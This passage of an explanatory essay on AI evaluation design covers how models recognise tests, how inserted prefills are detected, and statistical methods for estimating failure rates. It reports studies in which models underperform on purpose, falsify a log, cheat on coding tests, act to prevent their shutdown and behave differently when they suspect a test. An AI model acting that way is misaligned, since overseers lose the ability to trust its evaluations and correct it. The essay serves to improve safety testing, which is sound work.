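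The rise from 4.6% to 32.8% that Kissane and colleagues achieved with real prompts, tools and code was an average over 50 tests. In each, the model had to fix a program without changing the program's own tests, one of which was impossible to pass. With the real material, the judge was much less likely to label a transcript "too clean". It flagged inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because the more complicated environment was harder for the auditor to keep track of.

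The usual alternative to paired comparison is to show a judge one transcript and ask how realistic it is. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated transcripts this way from 0 to 10, it sometimes confidently rated real coding sessions as tests. Its ratings also clustered around a few values, which makes gradual improvements in realism hard to see. In a paired comparison, a judge that tends to rate everything as a test still has to choose one of the two transcripts, so that tendency matters less.

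But the win rate depends on what the real transcripts are like. Sonnet 4.5 judged real but harmful WildChat conversations to be less realistic than ordinary coding sessions. A judge could therefore identify many safety tests just by picking the more harmful transcript in each pair.

Some situations also look artificial even when their details are realistic. In one test, an agent learns that a new version will replace it and has a chance to prevent its shutdown. With real prompts, tools and code, the win rate was close to 0%. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the real material to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* likewise reports that awareness depends on how plausible the task is, not on how realistic the scenario is.

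An unrealistic test of a rare emergency may still be informative if the model would also mistake a real emergency for a test, because u and t are then both high and the gap between them is small. We have a little evidence that models make such mistakes. When Kissane and colleagues gave harmful prompts from real WildChat users to Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5, about 1% of the replies included reasoning about being in a test.

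### Does awareness change behaviour?

Sonnet 4.5 did not cheat significantly more or less often in the more realistic coding tests. The older Sonnet 3.7 cheated slightly more in them, but the error bars were large. Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that a situation is real or that it is a test. A win rate of 32.8% may be too low to reveal such a change.

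Metagaming also doesn't reliably predict behaviour. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examined o3, a 2025 reasoning model, during a stage of training that rewarded capability, before any safety training. Stated awareness in alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6%. Metagaming rose in both alignment and capability tests, including one where the length of the model's reasoning barely changed.

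In one of the alignment tests, the model privately answers a survey about its wish for power and then must give a safety board a copy, which it can falsify. The model reasoned about oversight more often as training went on, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started.

The next table compares o3 late in capability training with the released version on two other tests. One gives the model a reason to underperform on purpose, and the other pressures it to falsify a log.

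| Test | Metagaming: late training | Metagaming: released | Misaligned actions: late training | Misaligned actions: released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate underperformance | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Falsified log | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

Metagaming and misaligned actions rose together in one test and fell together in the other, so more metagaming did not go with better behaviour in either. Safety training changed much else about the model between the two versions, so these figures can't show what caused the changes. The fall in the log test is also ambiguous because the model may have learned either to behave well for good reasons or not to write its metagaming down.

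The incentives in a test also affect how much a model reasons about it. According to the instructions in the underperformance test, a score above a threshold will block the model's deployment. Reasoning about the evaluation increased during training in this version, but not in one where a score below the threshold would block deployment. A rate of stated awareness measured in one test therefore may not carry over to others.

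Stronger evidence comes from experiments that directly change a model's awareness of being tested. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reports that removing this awareness from a model's reasoning increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding it reduced that behaviour. Hobbhahn also describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed patterns in Sonnet 4.5's activations associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. Some of the added misbehaviour could have another cause, because suppressing a model's suspicion of fake content might also make it less suspicious of harmful requests.

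Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look safer. According to *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, a model may comply more readily with harmful prompts if it sees no real consequences. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied with risky requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described the request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it described the request as a test of its boundaries. A safety test can therefore underestimate or overestimate how often a model will misbehave in use.

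### Awareness that goes unstated

A model's statements that it is being tested are easy to count, and they already affect decisions about models. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often talked about being tested that the results would not be reliable.

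A low rate of models mentioning that they are being tested is less reassuring than a high rate is worrying, because a model may act on awareness it doesn't state. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, studied models trained to use type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often in tests than in real use. They resampled one model's reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. The model still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in test-like situations, and for a smaller model the gap was 65.3 points. Because the models had been trained to behave this way, the experiment shows that unstated awareness can affect behaviour but not how common this is.

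Heidari and colleagues looked for unstated awareness of being tested in six open-weight models, using prompts from the MASK honesty test. An LLM judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's replies. But a simple classifier trained on the models' activations distinguished MASK prompts from WildChat prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. MASK prompts also differ from ordinary chats in subject and style, so the classifier may have detected those differences as well as any awareness of being tested. Its scores correlated only weakly (below 0.19) with whether a reply mentioned a test.

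### Words the model didn't write

Testers sometimes insert text into a model's earlier turns, its reasoning or the start of its answer (a prefill). This lets them study the model in a rare situation, such as halfway through an act of sabotage, without waiting for it to get there by itself.

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models recognise inserted text as not their own. They used trivial preferences, such as whether a model prefers indie games or blockbusters, and kept only questions that the model answered consistently across seven wordings. They then inserted text favouring the other option and measured detection (the model, when asked, says the text is not its own) and resistance (the model moves back towards its usual answer).

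Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never denied writing its own text. With more explicit prompting, it detected 95% of insertions in its reasoning. Detection and resistance often did not occur together. When the inserted text was an earlier turn, Opus 4.5 resisted it without detecting it in 28% of cases and detected it but followed it in 4%. When the text was the start of the current answer, the figures were 12% and 28%.

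Resistance is weak evidence that a model has recognised an edit, because it depended mainly on whether the text contradicted the model's preference. A model that resisted may have been giving its usual answer. Detection depended more on style. Anthropic's models were more likely to detect inserted reasoning when a different model had reworded it, but the rewording had no consistent effect on resistance.

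The problem is more serious in tests that start with misconduct and check whether the model continues it. Opus 4.5 disowned the earlier messages in 88% of these tests. If it stops misbehaving because it doesn't recognise the misconduct as its own, the test doesn't show whether it would stop after misbehaving by itself. Wang and colleagues had no examples of Opus 4.5 misbehaving this badly unprompted, so they could not measure false alarms here, and the model might have disowned its own misconduct too.

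Some of the cues were artifacts. In one experiment, the testing software had left hidden formatting tags in messages from GPT-5.2. Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a reason for disowning the messages, and removing the tags substantially changed the results. Some models were also more likely to claim a coding session as their own if it had succeeded.

Models rarely point out artificial material unprompted. In a controlled comparison of 14 models, Claude Opus 4.6 distinguished original turns from replacements with an AUROC of 0.80 when asked. When the models only had to continue the conversation, they almost never mentioned the replacements, and only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did.

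Inserted text can also change a model's output even when the output doesn't mention the insertion. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured entropy, which is how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words. Entropy was three to four times lower when models were continuing their own text. Part of the effect comes from planning. When a model is asked to think of a food, it has usually chosen one before it starts writing. If the tester starts the answer with "Haggis is", the model's entropy is higher than if the question had been about haggis. These experiments used older models and simple prompts, so the effect on current agents is unknown.

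The largest forecasting errors in Deployment Simulation came mostly from the simulated environment rather than from the older model's replies. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related, and edits by a person or an unrelated model might have a larger effect.

### Evaluators that only read the result

A judge or reward model may be less sensitive to an artificial history than the model being tested, because it only has to assess existing text. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) separates the history's effect on the judge from its effect on the tested model in role-playing conversations. It kept the user's messages and the plot fixed but rewrote the character's earlier turns in a better and a worse version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked above Gemini 2.5 Pro after the better history and below it after the worse one.

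The researchers then kept the replies fixed and changed only the history that the judge saw. The stronger replies scored 0.49 higher on average than the weaker ones, while showing the judge the better history instead of the worse one lowered the average score by 0.16. The history affected the judge less than it affected the models, and in the opposite direction, because a weak reply looks worse after good writing. The experiment covered one judge on one kind of task, and it didn't test whether judges work more carefully when they recognise that their judgement is being tested.

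Asvin G. and Lindsey compared a model's activations in conversations containing its own turns with its activations when another model's turns replaced them. The activation patterns that track entropy and surprise were largely different in the two cases. A lie detector that reads activations and was trained on inserted lies could therefore fail on a model's own lies, even if the wording were identical.

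## How can the two kinds be combined?

Changing a single detail of a real conversation, such as the user's name, keeps almost all of it real and can still show what caused a difference in the reply. Replacing the model's earlier turns changes much more at once.

### Changing one detail of a real conversation

OpenAI took this approach in a 2024 study called First-Person Fairness, which tested whether ChatGPT treats users differently because of their names. (ChatGPT may know a name from its memory or from the user's settings.) The procedure has four steps:

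1. Take a prompt from a real conversation and leave its wording alone.
2. Generate one reply for a user with a typically female name and another for a user with a typically male name, or use names associated with different races.
3. Have a language model compare the replies and judge whether any difference reflects a harmful stereotype.
4. Average the results over many prompts, separately for each kind of task.

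OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* covered 66 tasks in nine domains, two genders, four races and ethnicities, and six language models. The overall quality of replies did not differ between groups. When the user's name changed the reply, less than 1% of the differences reflected a harmful stereotype. In one example, an older model responded to a request for five simple projects for "ECE" by suggesting early childhood education projects to Jessica and electrical and computer engineering projects to William.

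A single pair like this proves little, because two users called Jessica might also get different replies to such an ambiguous request. The tester has to show that differences match the stereotype more often than they go against it. The method also assumes that nothing else in the prompt reveals who the user is. If the user mentions being pregnant, changing the name to William creates a combination that would rarely occur in real use. OpenAI notes that the study used mostly English conversations and common US names, and that information other than names probably affects replies too.

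*Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) changes identity more explicitly, by placing statements such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional" before structured requests for advice. This gives the tester full control over the stated identity, but few people introduce themselves to a chatbot this way. Swapping names in a random sample of real prompts comes closer to measuring the effect on ordinary users.

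OpenAI later turned the method into a routine test with harder prompts. Its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 describes more than 600 prompts that had often led GPT-4o-mini to give biased replies. OpenAI considers them about ten times as difficult as normal traffic, so it divides the result by ten to estimate bias in typical use.

Dividing the rate of bias on hard prompts by ten to estimate the rate on ordinary ones assumes that the ratio between the two is the same for every model. Suppose training reduces bias from 5% to 1% on the hard prompts, but only from 0.5% to 0.4% on ordinary ones. The estimate would then be 0.1%, a quarter of the true rate.

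### Planting errors in realistic proportions

When natural failures are too scarce for a full test set, a tester can use the few available to decide which errors to plant:

1. Collect natural outputs, label the failures and sort them by type.
2. Calculate how common each type is.
3. Plant errors of each type in correct seeds, in the same proportions.
4. Check the planted errors and count the types again.

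In the earlier example of chatbots' errors about dissertations, 70% were invented titles, 20% were wrong universities and 10% were wrong years. A matched set of 500 items would have 350, 100 and 50 of these errors. The tester could instead plant equal numbers and weight the scores afterwards. If an evaluator catches 60% of the invented titles, 90% of the wrong universities and 95% of the wrong years, its weighted score is:

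0.7 × 60% + 0.2 × 90% + 0.1 × 95% = 69.5%

The unweighted average is about 82%. Using equal numbers of test items for each type gives a more precise score for the rare types, and the tester can change the weights when a new sample of natural failures is available.

The accuracy of the proportions depends on the sample. With 100 labelled failures, a type that makes up 2% of all failures has a 13% chance of not appearing (0.98¹⁰⁰).

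Some errors can't be planted in some seeds. A medical answer that mentions no drugs, for example, can't contain a wrong dose. *When Rubrics Fail* therefore describes a check in which two models must both classify an error type as applicable to an answer before a third model plants it. The paper's 13 error types come from published research and clinicians' advice, without figures for how often each occurs. The results can therefore show which medical errors an evaluator misses, but not what share of real errors it would miss.

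*Synthetic Data Generation for Grammatical Error Correction with Tagged Corruption Models* (2021) addresses the same problem for grammatical errors. A model can insert any of 25 types of error on request, and an algorithm assigns the types to sentences so that the whole set has the desired mix. The method was meant for producing training data, but a tester could also use it to produce test data.

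Filtering can skew the mix of error types. For *FormalRx* (2026), an LLM planted errors in formal versions of mathematical statements, producing about 70,000 candidates. Around 56,000 compiled, and 52,521 of those passed a check in which a second LLM reclassified the errors. If one type of error often stops a statement from compiling, that type will be too rare in the final set.

Matching the types of error may not be enough, since the models that Wu and colleagues trained on closely matched errors still missed many real ones. A tester could also match the locations by planting errors only at steps where sampled models have failed. This might not help, since more complex ways of choosing the locations made no difference in the training experiment.

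### Checking a large edited set against a small natural one

A tester can also leave the planted errors unchanged and check whether they lead to the same conclusions as natural ones, by running the same evaluators on both sets and comparing the rankings. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) treats agreement on the order of models as the minimum requirement for a synthetic benchmark, even if the scores differ.

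The two sets should be as similar as possible in everything except the source of the errors. *OptArgus* (2026) does this for systems that detect the mistakes LLMs make when turning a practical problem into equations. It tests the detectors on planted errors and on the natural output of a panel of models, which experts labelled. Both sets are based on the same 484 verified problems. If the detectors' ranking changes between the sets, the change can't be due to different problems, whereas it could be in the comparison of PRMBench with ProcessBench.

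The correlation between the rankings needs a confidence interval. A common approximation for a correlation r across n evaluators starts by calculating:

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

The 95% interval for z is z ± 1.96/√(n − 3), where n is the number of evaluators. Adding test items doesn't increase n. The formula r = (e²ᶻ − 1)/(e²ᶻ + 1) converts the ends of the interval back into correlations. For rank correlations, the interval tends to be slightly too narrow.

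*STCALIR* (2026) ranked 11 search systems for Algerian legal documents using human labels, and compared the results with rankings that used partly synthetic labels. The lowest Spearman correlation between the two was 0.918, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.71 to 0.98 (Fisher z-transformation).

Kendall's τ, another rank correlation, is easier to interpret. If there are no ties, (1 − τ)/2 is the share of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders (*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, 2026). The lowest τ for the search systems was 0.818, which means 5 of the 55 pairs were in opposite orders.

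A low correlation may also come from noise in the small natural set. *BenchBrowser* (2026) estimates this noise by repeatedly drawing two random subsets of the trusted items and comparing the rankings they produce. If the rankings from two natural subsets correlate with a τ of only 0.80, a τ of 0.78 between the natural and perturbed sets is about as good as the tester could expect.

Results from natural or human-written tests can also differ for other reasons. In *Benchmark^2* (2026), model rankings on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition correlated with rankings on other mathematics benchmarks at a τ of only about 0.62 to 0.71.

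The perturbed set must also be hard enough to separate the evaluators. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) describes a machine-written test that was too easy. The models' scores were so close together that their ranking looked odd, and it had a correlation of 0.753 with the ranking on the human-written test.

### Oversampling risky conversations

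Rankings can't show how often a model fails. To estimate a rate without an enormous random sample, a tester can divide real traffic into groups by risk, sample more heavily from the risky group, and then weight each group by its true share:

estimated rate = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂

W₁ and W₂ are the groups' shares of all traffic, and p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates in the samples from each group.

Suppose 1% of conversations are high-risk, and the model fails in 2% of those and 0.01% of the rest. The true failure rate is 0.01 × 2% + 0.99 × 0.01% = 0.0299%. In a sample split evenly between the two groups, the model fails in 1.005% of conversations, about 34 times the true rate. Weighting each group's failure rate by its share of all conversations brings the estimate back to 0.0299%.

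An even split finds many failures, but it isn't the most precise way to estimate the overall failure rate. The table compares three ways to choose 20,000 conversations.

| Sample | High-risk conversations | Expected failures | Standard error of the estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 200 | 6 | 0.0122 points |
| Even split | 10,000 | 201 | 0.0100 points |
| Most precise split | about 2,480 | 51 | 0.0080 points |

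With the even split, most of the uncertainty comes from the ordinary conversations. Each failure there counts 99 times as much as a high-risk one, and the tester expects to see only one. There is a 37% chance of seeing none, and by the 3/n rule the failure rate in that group could then still be up to 0.03%. The estimate is most precise when each group's sample size is proportional to W√(p(1 − p)). The tester doesn't know p in advance but can estimate it from a small pilot sample.

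The method used to sort conversations into high-risk and ordinary groups can make mistakes without biasing the result. If it puts some dangerous conversations in the ordinary group, random sampling from that group can still find them, though the estimate will be less precise. This works only if the tester knows each group's share of traffic and samples at random within each group. A set of difficult prompts chosen by hand meets neither condition, so no weighting can turn its score into a rate for overall traffic.

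Some methods give every conversation its own probability of selection instead of using groups. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) weights each sampled case by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is how often case x occurs in real traffic and q(x) is how often the sampling method picks it. A few very large weights can make the estimate unstable. One remedy is to divide the weighted total by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cases, as *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) does for some sampling methods.

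A model may also fail in only a small share of its replies to the same prompt. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate many replies at once and pause at intervals to shift effort towards the partial replies that seem most likely to end in the failure. They use signals from inside the model to choose these replies, then weight the results to correct for the selection. The original model still writes all the text, and it isn't told to fail. In tests on safety-related tasks, this method estimated failure rates more efficiently and reliably than ordinary sampling. It doesn't measure how often users send such prompts.

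### Correcting an automatic judge with human labels

Weighting corrects for how the tester chose the conversations, but not for mistakes in the labels. An LLM judge can label thousands of natural outputs cheaply, and if it raises too many false alarms, more outputs will only make the wrong answer look more precise. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small set of human labels to measure the judge's error and subtract it. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this estimator for a failure rate:

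θ̂ = p̂ − (1/m) Σ(ŷⱼ − yⱼ)

Here p̂ is the share of outputs in the large set that the judge labels as failures. Each of the m outputs in the smaller set has one label from the judge (ŷⱼ) and one from a person (yⱼ), where 1 means a failure and 0 means no failure.

Suppose a judge flags 8% of 10,000 outputs. People then label another 500, chosen at random from the same traffic. The judge flags 45 of these (9%) and people flag 30 (6%), including 28 that the judge also flagged. The judge therefore overstates the rate by 3 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 8% − 3% = 5%.

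| Method | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 8% | 7.5–8.5% |
| People alone | 6% | 3.9–8.1% |
| Judge corrected by people | 5% | 3.2–6.8% |

The judge alone gives the narrowest interval, but that interval doesn't account for the judge's bias. The corrected estimate is as precise as one from about 690 human labels alone. More automatic labels would barely help, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 500 outputs that people checked. An unlimited number would narrow the interval only to about 3.3–6.7%.

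A poor judge can make the estimate worse. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people's preferences between chatbot responses 68.34% of the time. If people choose each side equally often and the judge errs equally often in each direction, its errors have a variance of about 0.32, compared with 0.25 for the human votes. The basic correction would then be less precise than using the human votes alone. An extension, PPI++, reduces the judge's influence when its labels are not informative enough, and the paper's own method tries to keep only the labels on which the judge and people are likely to agree.

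The method treats the human labels as correct, so it can't fix errors that the labelers also miss. It also needs new human labels when the judge or the traffic changes. A random sample of 500 outputs will probably contain no very rare failures, so the tester would have to oversample risky cases for human review and weight the corrections to account for this.

Prediction-powered inference also works for other measures. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts it to search engines, where people label individual documents but the score applies to a whole query. The researchers tested it on a public benchmark and in a live comparison of two versions of a product.

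### Choosing material for a purpose

The table matches common purposes with suitable material.

| Purpose | Material | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a cause | Real prompts or outputs with one property edited | Include harmless edits as controls |
| Checking consistency | Paraphrase variants of real prompts or outputs | Confirm that the verdict stays the same |
| Ranking evaluators | A large perturbed set and a small natural one | Give a confidence interval for the correlation between rankings |
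| Estimating a rate | Natural outputs from a random or weighted sample | Use human labels to correct the judge |
| Probing rare severe failures | Constructed situations, with real prompts and tools where possible | Estimate separately how often the situation arises |

### Disclosing where the items came from

Readers can't tell which of these purposes a test suits unless its makers explain where the items came from. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has some good examples of such explanations. One test of factual accuracy uses conversations in which users had reported errors, and OpenAI warns that the error rates will be much higher than in normal use. For a set of jailbreaks, the company says that attacker models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, which helps explain those models' lower scores. Half the prompts came from an attacker that had not supplied any training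 data.

A report on an evaluation should disclose:

- the source and date of the prompts or seeds, and the probability of selecting each kind
- which items are natural, induced or edited, with the models and instructions that produced them
- the number of items each filter removed, and any models whose mistakes decided what stayed
- the mix of failure types, and whether it reflects real frequencies
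- who or what assigned the verdicts, and how often a second labeller agreed
- any model that both helped to make or label the items and took the test.

Agreement figures are useful even when they are low, because they help readers avoid making too much of a small difference between two evaluators. For *When Rubrics Fail*, 12 reviewers with clinical training checked 117 pairs of original and altered answers, two to a pair. In 80.3% of the reviews, they judged that the planted error would change the patient's diagnosis or care, but the two reviewers agreed on only 69.2% of the pairs.
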